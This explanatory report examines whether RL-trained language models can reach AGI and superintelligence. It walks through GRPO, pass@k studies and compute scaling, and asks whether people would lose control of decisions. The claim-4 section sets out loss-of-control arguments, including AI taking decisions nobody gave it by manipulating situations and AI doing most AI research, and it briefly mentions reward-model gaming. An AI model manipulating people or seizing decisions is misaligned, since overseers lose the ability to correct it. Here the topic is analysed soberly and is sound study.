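# Whether language models trained with reinforcement learning can reach superintelligence, and whether people would then lose control of decisions

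## The argument in four steps and the terms it uses

Large language models (LLMs), which chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on, are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of that later training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Some researchers and company heads believe that LLMs trained with RL will, with enough computing power, reach and then exceed human-level ability. Some people conclude that humans would then stop deciding what happens, because the machines would make better decisions and act faster than anyone overseeing them.

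The steps of this argument can be judged separately, although people tend to accept or reject them together. Someone who thinks LLMs won't lead to superintelligence can still expect people to lose control of decisions to AI. It is also consistent to expect superintelligence from LLMs within a few years and think that people will stay in charge of it.

### How an LLM comes to work

A neural network is a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the network over an enormous amount of mostly human-made data. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability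 of one in a hundred gives 4.6. An automatic procedure then shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. Nobody teaches the network chemistry directly, but it has to learn a good deal of chemistry to predict a chemistry textbook well.

RL comes after pretraining. At first it mostly meant that people rated the model's answers. Increasingly, developers put the model in a practice environment full of coding problems and proofs, where a program can check each attempt, as the AI news site Transformer explains in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The score from such a check is called a verifiable reward. Most of what a model knows still comes from pretraining, and RL refines how it reasons with that knowledge. But over the past year, the later training stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining in their use of computing power, according to *From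 AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026).

After training ends, the weights stay fixed, but developers can still vary the inference compute, which is the computing power the model uses while working on a task. With more of it, a model can write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. It can also work as an agent, which means it runs in a loop, picking an action such as running a program or opening a web page, reading the result, and picking the next action until the task is finished. Several agents can split a job between them. Because an agent's weights don't change as it works, it can carry what it works out into a later session only by saving it in notes.

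### The four claims

1. LLMs trained with RL can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.
2. The same method continues to superintelligence, which outperforms the best people, and on some definitions large organizations, at nearly all cognitive work.
3. The resulting systems improve and act faster than people can follow.
4. People therefore lose effective control of decisions: the practical ability to understand a decision, change it in time and make the change stick, whatever authority they keep on paper.

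Claim 2 depends on claim 1, because a system that beats the best people at nearly everything must first match ordinary people at nearly everything. Claim 1 could be true without claim 2, since a method that learns largely from human work might level off near the human level.

Claim 3 combines acting fast with improving fast. Acting fast takes very little intelligence. For example, trading programs already buy and sell faster than anyone can watch. Improving fast does take AI that is good at AI research, but that is only one profession, and a system might master it but fail at many others. Genewein and colleagues list the advantages of digital systems over brains. Faster hardware speeds up their processing, developers can copy them with everything they have learned, and the copies can share experience at high bandwidth. A system with only human-level ability would have all of these advantages.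 So claim 3 could come true before claim 2, and might bring claim 2 about.

Claim 4 depends less on the earlier claims than its "therefore" suggests. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is existential risk) reaches the same conclusion without mentioning LLMs. Its premise is that AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions. People will then hand over most decisions where competence matters, and the systems will often be able to take others that nobody meant to give them, by manipulating the situation. If AI makes most decisions, humans lose control of the future. AI Impacts adds that the superiority could lie in quality of thought, speed, or low cost. Low cost matters a lot here because it doesn't require superintelligence. An organization might hand its decisions to a system that judges no better than its staff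 but costs a hundredth as much.

Refuting claim 1 therefore weakens claim 4 but doesn't refute it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives claim 1 a probability of 50%, and thinks the chance of losing control is 40% if LLMs reach AGI and 20% if they don't. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 30%. Proof that LLMs will never reach AGI would lower it to 20%, which is still high. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, take this view of their own argument. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on the book's companion website, they say the answer is unclear and that other approaches may get there soon even if LLMs don't.

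Claim 4 can also be false even if the other three are true. The main counterargument AI Impacts records is that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their wishes. For example, a driver who lets a navigation app pick the route still chooses the destination. This is a serious objection to the step from "AI makes most decisions" to "humans lose control". Whether it succeeds depends on what people can still check and reverse after they delegate, which has little to do with the training method.

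People who expect humans to lose control disagree about when it would happen. *Keep The Future Human* puts the loss at AGI, before superintelligence. Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, sees an early version of it inside the AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI do most of the work of developing better AI, which leaves people reading reports on experiments they did not run. That would link claim 3 directly to claim 4. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who could see no outcome other than permanent human disempowerment once superintelligence exists. This remark goes directly from claim 2 to claim 4 and gives no argument for the step, though it is evidence of what some people building these systems believe.

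### What counts as AGI

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. Claim 1 is long settled, nearly settled or wide open, depending on the definition of AGI.

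Claim 1 came true years ago on the loosest definition of AGI. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. The first LLMs were general despite being barely articulate, unlike pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that "we got AGI when we started to have language". If that is all AGI means, claim 1 doesn't help show that people would lose control of decisions, because they didn't lose control to the chatbots of 2023.

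Genewein and colleagues set the bar for AGI at the median human on most cognitive tasks, so a system could be hopeless at a few tasks and still qualify. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set a stricter standard, the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a theory from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, to divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

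Newer models have since overtaken the two that were scored, but the scores still matter because both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. A model with full marks on the other nine abilities would score 90%. On this definition it would not be AGI, so claim 1 depends largely on whether systems with fixed weights can acquire lasting memory, perhaps from a component outside the network. The same gap might not matter on the DeepMind definition.

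A similar divide appears throughout the literature. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sorts definitions partly by whether they concern what a system can do or how well it learns. LLMs do better on the first kind. Joscha Bach, an early champion of the idea of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to ingest the entire internet. That objection is about how a system learns, so success at tasks would not answer it, however great.

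Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets the standard at human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he has proposed an "Einstein Test", which very few humans would pass. A system would be trained only on what people knew in 1911, then tested on whether it can derive general relativity.

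The most useful definition for claim 4 is probably a plainer one: AI that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as a common measure in expert surveys. It suits claim 4 because decisions move to machines when machines can do the jobs in which people make those decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that their score does not directly predict automation, so a system might score well below 100% and still run a purchasing department.

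### What counts as superintelligence

The older definitions compare a machine with individual minds. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) traces them from the mathematician I. J. Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 1965, Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. The resulting definition is a system that thinks far better than the most gifted people in nearly every field.

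Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with organizations instead. They require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology of 2010. Without that limit, they could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer, and the comparison would no longer work.

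Genewein and colleagues would place a system that equalled the leading specialist in every field between AGI and superintelligence. If the system then became much better than each specialist, it would meet the older definition of superintelligence but could still be less capable than a research institute. Their definition is stricter in that respect, which makes claim 2 harder to satisfy.

But many AI systems working together might also meet their bar, since an organization is mostly many people working at once and AI systems are easy to copy. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would fall short of superintelligence. If so, claim 2 could come true with no single system cleverer than a person, and the obstacle would be the supply of chips and electricity. However, copies of one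 model may not complement each other as a chemist and an engineer do. Genewein and colleagues treat this as an open research question.

### What "enough" means

People who say that LLMs are enough, or not enough, to reach AGI may have any of three things in mind.

The strictest version of the claim is that today's recipe reaches superintelligence through scale alone. Few people seem to believe this. Genewein and colleagues describe the recipe as pretraining, fine-tuning with RL, extra inference compute, document retrieval and tool use. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that it is insufficient for human-level AGI as it stands. The missing ingredients they name include far longer memory, continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after training ends) and robust decision-making in interactive settings.

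A looser version allows additions, such as better memory, more tools and many cooperating agents, as long as an LLM stays at the core. Genewein and colleagues think the present approach may well evolve smoothly to AGI, more by adding components than by replacing them. A 2026 result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the player has to work out without instructions, shows how much an addition can matter. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Most of the shortfall in the standard set-up was therefore due to the memory around the model. Still, learning a job over several months requires much more than preserving reasoning during a puzzle, and the organization behind the benchmark cautions that a near-perfect score does not prove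 AGI.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that additions of this sort are necessary. A single network that serves many different tasks has to compromise between the weights that would suit each task best, which increases its error. Routing each task to a specialist avoids this compromise. They estimate that with N training examples the single model's error shrinks as N^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem (roughly, the number of independent ways the inputs can vary). For K specialists, the error shrinks as K·N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the hardest sub-task. If D is 20 and d is 5, halving the error takes about a million times as much data for the single model and 32 times as much for the specialists.

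The gap is that wide because the theorem assumes that routing is almost perfect and that the single model makes no use of the structure of its tasks. A large network can learn to do some routing internally, so the theorem is weak evidence about real LLMs. The working examples Liao and colleagues give, such as the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code, contain LLMs. If Liao and colleagues are right, the strict version is false, but the looser one could still be true.

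The loosest version is that today's recipe only has to keep working until AI systems built with it find a better one. Genewein and colleagues note that even if neural networks of the present kind can't reach AGI, AI systems short of AGI may help accelerate the research that leads to something better. This is a much weaker claim, because the systems would speed up researchers rather than find the replacement for them, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely either is. If a replacement were found this way, the critics would be right about LLMs, but the forecast would still come true. Claim 4 hardly depends on whether the system making the decisions is an LLM or something that an LLM helped to design.

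Once these versions are separated, the public dispute over claim 1 looks less like a clash between two camps. Brockman said of text models, in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that "it is going to go to AGI", and he considers the debate settled. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has held the same basic view of scaling since 2017, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Transformer reports the views of several dissenters. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that scaling LLMs alone will reach human-level AI and is building a different architecture. David Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind, wants systems that learn from their own experience without imitating human data. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, thinks LLMs alone cannot produce truly new ideas, but he proposes joining a language model to a symbolic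 reasoning procedure, which arguably adds to the recipe rather than rejecting it.

Hassabis told an interviewer that existing techniques might scale to AGI "with some innovation", and he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. Yet Kanchwala reports that he also expects AGI within two to three years. These views are consistent only if he expects researchers to find any missing ideas soon.

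## How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Claim 1, that LLMs trained with RL can reach AGI, depends partly on whether RL can build abilities that pretraining left out. If it can, more RL could take a model beyond what it learned from human-made data. If RL only makes a model use its existing abilities more dependably, claim 1 is true only if pretraining already provides the abilities AGI requires. Researchers disagree about which is the case, and much of the disagreement arises because a model trained with RL learns only from answers it produces itself.

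### One training step

Suppose the task is a competition math problem whose answer is 73. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks each piece of text partly at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. A program checks only the final answers, giving a reward of 1 for 73 and 0 for anything else. Say two of the eight answers are right.

The training procedure now needs to know how strongly to encourage or discourage each answer. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each answer with the rest of its group and computes an advantage, A:

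A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With two right answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73. Each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate the model's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing power.

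The last part of the step shifts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The weights move along the sum of A × ∇ log π(answer | task), where A is the answer's advantage, π is the probability the model gives to the answer, and ∇ log π is the direction that raises that probability fastest. To keep the change small, GRPO's objective gives no further credit once an answer's probability has risen by a set ratio, and it penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model.

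Every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so the update reinforces a pointless detour in a right answer and discourages the sound steps in an answer that went wrong only in its last line. Training favors useful steps only over many problems, because they appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

The advantages depend heavily on how many of the eight answers are right:

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
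|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When only one of the eight answers is right, it gets the strongest push. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens when all eight are right, but then the model has little left to learn from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the all-wrong case matters so much because it is most likely on problems just beyond the model's ability.

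DeepSeek made this kind of training famous in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. At each step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The reward was based on checking final answers, running code, and whether the model set out its reasoning in the required format. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school math competition, the model's first-try accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to go back and check its own work, although nobody had explicitly trained it to.

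DeepSeek took this as a sign that RL lets a model develop advanced strategies by itself. But the pretraining data already included a great deal of human reasoning, including examples of people noticing and fixing their own mistakes, so the jump in accuracy doesn't show how much of the skill the model had before RL.

### Scores from people and scores from programs

In the older kind of RL, based on human preferences, people pick the better of two answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as turning human judgments into a reusable evaluator. GRPO can update the LLM as before, since it works with either kind of score.

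Preference scores cover qualities that have no single right answer, such as whether a reply is helpful or harmless. But the reward model only approximates what people want, and training can push an LLM toward answers that the reward model scores too highly (a later section covers this kind of gaming). DeepSeek therefore used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks. For the finished R1, it added preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of a second RL stage, because using them for longer could lead to gaming. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, ranked the 66,000 pairs of answers behind R1's helpfulness scores, judging each pair four times.

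The difference matters for claim 1 because a verifiable reward can give a high score to work that human judges would fail to appreciate, which a reward that imitates their judgment can't reliably do. A proof checker, for example, accepts a valid proof whether or not any person could have found it. People still have to supply the problem and the correct answer or test, and plenty of work has neither an answer nor a test. Whether training on checkable tasks also improves a model at that work is a separate question. The dispute over new abilities is about tasks that can be scored automatically and correctly.

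### Counting what a model can solve at all

An ordinary benchmark score can't distinguish a new ability from better use of an old one. Researchers therefore give the model many attempts. If it gets a problem right with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 1% of tries, it has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^256) of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of tries, the chance is about 23%. The ordinary score, pass@1, measures success on a single try. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 tries is right, which comes closer to counting the problems a model can solve at all, provided there is a way to pick out the right attempt.

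The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before RL a model solves one problem in 10% of tries and another in 1%. Its average pass@1 is 5.5% and its average pass@256 is 96%. After RL, it solves the first problem in 90% of tries but can no longer solve the second. Its average pass@1 rises to 45%, which makes it far more useful, while its average pass@256 falls to 50%.

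DeepSeek had reported a similar result in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where RL made the majority vote among a model's answers more accurate but did not improve pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues then tested the pattern much more widely in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared base models, which have not yet had RL, with RL-trained versions of the same models. The models had 7 to 32 billion weights, and the tasks covered math, programming and reasoning about images. Each model got up to 1,024 attempts per problem on the hardest math sets.

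The RL-trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also tracked a 7-billion-weight model through 450 steps of GRPO. On test problems outside its training data, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

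The base model also solved nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that the RL-trained model solved. In a set of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

The base model could get some answers right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On AIME problems that the base model rarely got right, it had at least one sound line of reasoning for five of the six they could judge. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a guess almost never passes a full set of tests. The paper has weaker evidence that the base model already assigns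 high probability to the RL-trained model's reasoning, because Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

In one comparison, a small model learned from solutions written by a much stronger model, a method called distillation, and its pass@k rose at every k. This suggests that the network was large enough to learn better reasoning than RL on the model's own attempts had found, so network size alone does not explain the limit on RL.

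If these results hold for RL in general, claim 1 could still be true, but it would depend on what models learn in pretraining. The 7-billion-weight model solved 28% of the test problems on the first try after RL, but it had solved 69% in 256 tries before RL, so greater reliability alone could have added about 40 points. A large pretrained model might already have most of the abilities AGI requires in this unreliable form, and RL could then make them reliable. Claim 2 is harder to defend, because superintelligence needs abilities that may never appear in any base model's answers in a realistic number of tries.

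### Longer training

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether much more RL would change the result. Liu and colleagues concluded in *ProRL* (2025) that it does. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes *ProRL* as presenting evidence that prolonged RL can uncover behaviors that the base model doesn't produce even under extensive sampling. If that is right, RL can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model, and claim 1 doesn't require pretraining to supply all of them.

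The complaint about short training has some merit. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run used about 460,000 sampled answers, less than a tenth of what DeepSeek used. But short training can't be the whole explanation, because pass@256 fell over those 450 steps.

A later paper, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), counts against a simple reading of ProRL. It compares 20 publicly released RL-trained models with their base models on physics and math. Every model works under a limit on how much text it may write, and one that reaches the limit before finishing scores zero even if its reasoning was on course. Yang therefore split each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the limit, being right more often once finished, and "reach". A problem counts toward reach if the RL-trained model solves it and the base model finished all eight of its attempts but got every one wrong. Problems that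 only the base model solves count against reach.

When limits were tight, RL mostly helped the models finish their answers. On the problems where RL had helped most at the tightest limit, the RL-trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%. When the limit was 16 times as large, the base models scored 80%. Where the base models already had enough room to finish, nearly all of the gain came from solving problems more reliably. Solving problems that the base models could not solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved, and found a real difference in physics in only five. In the rest, the difference disappeared with more attempts or concerned the form of the answer.

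One of the 20 models was ProRL v2, a successor to the model in the original paper. On physics, its whole gain at the length limit it had trained under came from finishing more of its answers. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps barely correlated (0.13) with how many new problems a model could solve dependably. This is evidence that longer training doesn't reliably produce new abilities, although it doesn't directly overturn the original ProRL result. The definition of reach is also strict. ProRL v2 gains 6.7 points if problems that the base model never solved count as new even when it ran out of space on some attempts.

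Yang's result probably reflects common training recipes more than the limits of RL. All 20 base models had already learned to reason from stronger models or extensive training, so RL may have had few easy discoveries left to make. The largest had 32 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have. The tasks were single questions, whereas Yue and colleagues had suggested that RL might find new things when a model acts over many turns and sees the results. *KARL* (2026) offers some support for that suggestion. It used RL to train agents that search through documents, and their best score among k attempts rose at every k measured, including on prompts the model had not solved before.

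### When RL reaches new problems

The best explanation of the conflicting results starts with the all-wrong group. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, built a small experiment around it. Three small models learned to perform two operations on five-digit strings almost perfectly: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Qu then tested the models on chains of two to four steps that mixed the two operations. Before RL, none of the models solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 tries each.

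Two of the three models still scored zero after RL. The third model's first-try score rose to about 48%. Qu found in its training records that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before RL began. Those few successes gave GRPO something to reinforce. The other two models could also start learning with help. After one of them was given 100 worked examples of mixed chains, its first-try score was 6%, and RL raised that to 45%.

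The model therefore had to combine the parts of a solution by chance at least occasionally, even if it had already learned each part. After that, RL could help a great deal. Qu argues that no one can say in general whether RL creates new abilities without specifying what the model can already do. RL makes a model more likely to produce solutions it sometimes finds, and may help it combine skills it has. If the model lacks a skill altogether, it usually needs other training first.

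Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reached a similar view using models they had pretrained themselves, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL on problems in that range improved pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, as in the results of Yue and colleagues. RL on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues call the 11-to-14 range the model's "edge of competence".

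They also varied how often pretraining included a second kind of story problem with the same underlying arithmetic. RL failed to carry the skill over to these problems when they made up 0.1% of the data or less, but succeeded when they made up 1%. So pretraining has to include some examples of the second kind, but a small share can be enough. The models had only 100 million weights and worked only on arithmetic problems, which makes the causes clear but leaves it uncertain whether the results extend to large models.

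Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the base models in the study by Yue and colleagues outperformed the RL-trained models at large k partly because the training problems left little room to improve pass@k at large k. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its success rate is roughly 1/8 and its pass@256 is about 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can concentrate the model on the kinds of solution it already produces most often, making it less likely to find rare solutions to other problems.

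In their own training run, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks barely moved between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during the same run, but the model lost more problems than it gained, so a count of total coverage would show only the net loss.

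Some of those gains may be luck, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. In a second, more convincing experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO would not have changed the model on those problems, because it subtracts the group's mean score, which leaves zero when every answer scores the same. Chen and colleagues scored wrong answers as −1 and did not subtract the mean, so each update made the model less likely to repeat its wrong answers and more likely to try others. A refined version of the method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but on three of them the gain was 0.4 points or less. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME, it was 10 points, or three problems out of 30.

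Standard RL does most of its training where it can't add abilities, so the fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues found after such training is not evidence that RL in general can't add them. The evidence that RL can add substantially to a model's abilities remains modest.

Gains were larger when the model had outside help, and a few dozen good examples were enough to make some problems learnable that had been out of reach. Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers to find problems at the edge of each model's ability. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then ran ordinary GRPO. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL alone lowered it by half a point.

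A difficulty for claim 1 is that the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from. People can write examples for it as long as they know the solutions. For problems people can't solve, the model would have to find its own first successes, perhaps by making a very large number of attempts or by working up through easier versions of a problem. Both methods use computing power, and the next section discusses how much ability a model gains from it.

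Studies of what changes inside the networks have not settled the matter. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL alters which answers a model gives without reshaping how it internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features tied to reasoning that were undetectable early in RL and clearly present by the end. These findings can both be right, because the first study examined how networks represent one kind of mistake, while the second searched for reasoning features in general and found a small group of new ones alongside those that RL had only strengthened.

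### How reliability can become a new ability

On long tasks, the distinction between making a model more reliable and giving it new abilities starts to become unclear, though both sides of the dispute tend to treat reliability as the lesser gain. Suppose a solution has 100 steps, each of which must succeed, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model solves the problem about once in 38,000 tries, and even with 256 attempts it has less than a 1% chance of solving it. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model solves the problem on 37% of tries, even though it has learned no new step.

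*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the obstacle a "multiplicative barrier" and argues that RL produces new abilities because practice on problems a model can already solve makes its steps reliable enough for problems it could not solve before. This fits the arithmetic experiment of Zhang and colleagues, where training on problems with 11 to 14 operations helped with problems that had 15 to 20. It is also compatible with Yang's finding that RL rarely adds a new step. Yang took a sample of physics problems where RL had raised a model's success rate and checked 26 steps responsible for the improvement. The base model had written each step in at least one attempt, but it often failed to carry the step through.

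This is probably the strongest reason to think RL can do what claim 1 requires even if Yue and colleagues are right about where the reasoning comes from. Most jobs are a long series of fairly ordinary steps, and a worker who gets each step right only 90% of the time can't be left to do them alone. An employer also can't usually wait for 256 attempts and pick the best, so whether a machine can take over the work depends more on first-try success than on pass@256.

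The argument fails wherever a task needs a step that the model almost never takes. If one of the 100 steps has a probability near zero, perfecting the other 99 doesn't help. Yuan Cao's objection that LLMs alone can't produce truly new ideas can be read as a claim that such steps exist and that important discoveries depend on them. Nearly every step that ordinary work requires probably appears in the training data, so the objection is less serious for AGI at the level of the median human than for claim 2, where the system has to do things that the best people have not yet done.

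## How much ability more computing power buys

If a model's ability keeps rising with the computing power a company buys, claim 1 may come true with little more than money and time. But if each gain costs many times more than the one before, the money could run out before that happens.

### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

Amodei wrote down the optimistic view in 2017, in a document he titled "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He went through it again in February 2026 with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thinks clever new methods matter very little, and that progress depends on seven things:

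1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which has to cover a broad range
4. the length of training
5. an objective that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting text or reaching a goal in RL
6. normalization
7. conditioning (like normalization, a way to keep the numbers in a huge calculation stable).

Amodei told Patel that RL now scales just as pretraining did. Other companies had published results showing that a model's math contest scores were log-linear in the length of RL training, and he said Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks, though he gave no figures. He sees a 90% chance that AI will become a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one fundamental doubt is about tasks that no program can check.

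A log-linear relationship has the form

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the gain from each tenfold increase. If b is 15 points, a model that scores 20% will reach 35% with 10 times the compute, 50% with 100 times, 65% with 1,000 times and 80% with 10,000 times. The gains are equal, but the first takes 9 extra units of compute and the fourth takes 9,000.

The straight line can support optimism, because more compute has kept raising scores, or pessimism, because steady progress requires exponential growth in compute. On any one test, the line must eventually flatten, because no score can exceed 100%.

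### Ord's comparison of training and inference

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes the pessimistic case in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025). He estimates that RL training needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

His main evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's 2024 launch of o1, its first reasoning model, showing accuracy on the AIME math competition. Accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% as RL compute grew a hundredfold, and from roughly 20% to 80% as inference compute grew by the same factor. The RL line is about half as steep, so matching the gain from two tenfold increases in inference compute takes four in RL compute. A later OpenAI chart covers four tenfold increases in RL compute across o1 and its successor o3, and accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%.

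Ord also checked the rule indirectly. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores while writing about a third as much text. This fits the rule, which predicts that a tenfold increase in RL should be worth about a threefold increase in inference. GPT-5 improved on o3 by a similar factor on tests of software and science, but this comparison can't confirm the rule because OpenAI has not published how much RL went into GPT-5, and Ord infers a tenfold increase from the result.

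Companies accepted such poor returns because RL initially used so little compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that RL had reached that level with its model Grok 4 in July 2025.

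The gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord then estimates that an equally large gain from RL would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, this would mean replacing every chip with five data centers the size of the original one. He expected another jump or two from 10 or 100 times more RL compute, and expected gains after that to require much larger increases.

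The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. It comes mostly from one company's charts for one math competition, although Ord points out that the other leading companies keep such data confidential. The million figure is even less certain, because it combines the rule with two estimates of how inference trades off against training, one of which comes from board games.

The comparison with inference is also a little misleading, because RL and inference compute work together. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with 3.6, its likely base model, and found that RL gave a modest improvement at a fixed length of answer. RL also let the model make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long, which improved it much more. A company pays for RL once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, so an RL gain can be worth having even if it takes far more compute than the same gain from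 longer reasoning. Ord accepts this, and concludes that future gains will come increasingly from longer and costlier reasoning, which would make very capable systems expensive to run.

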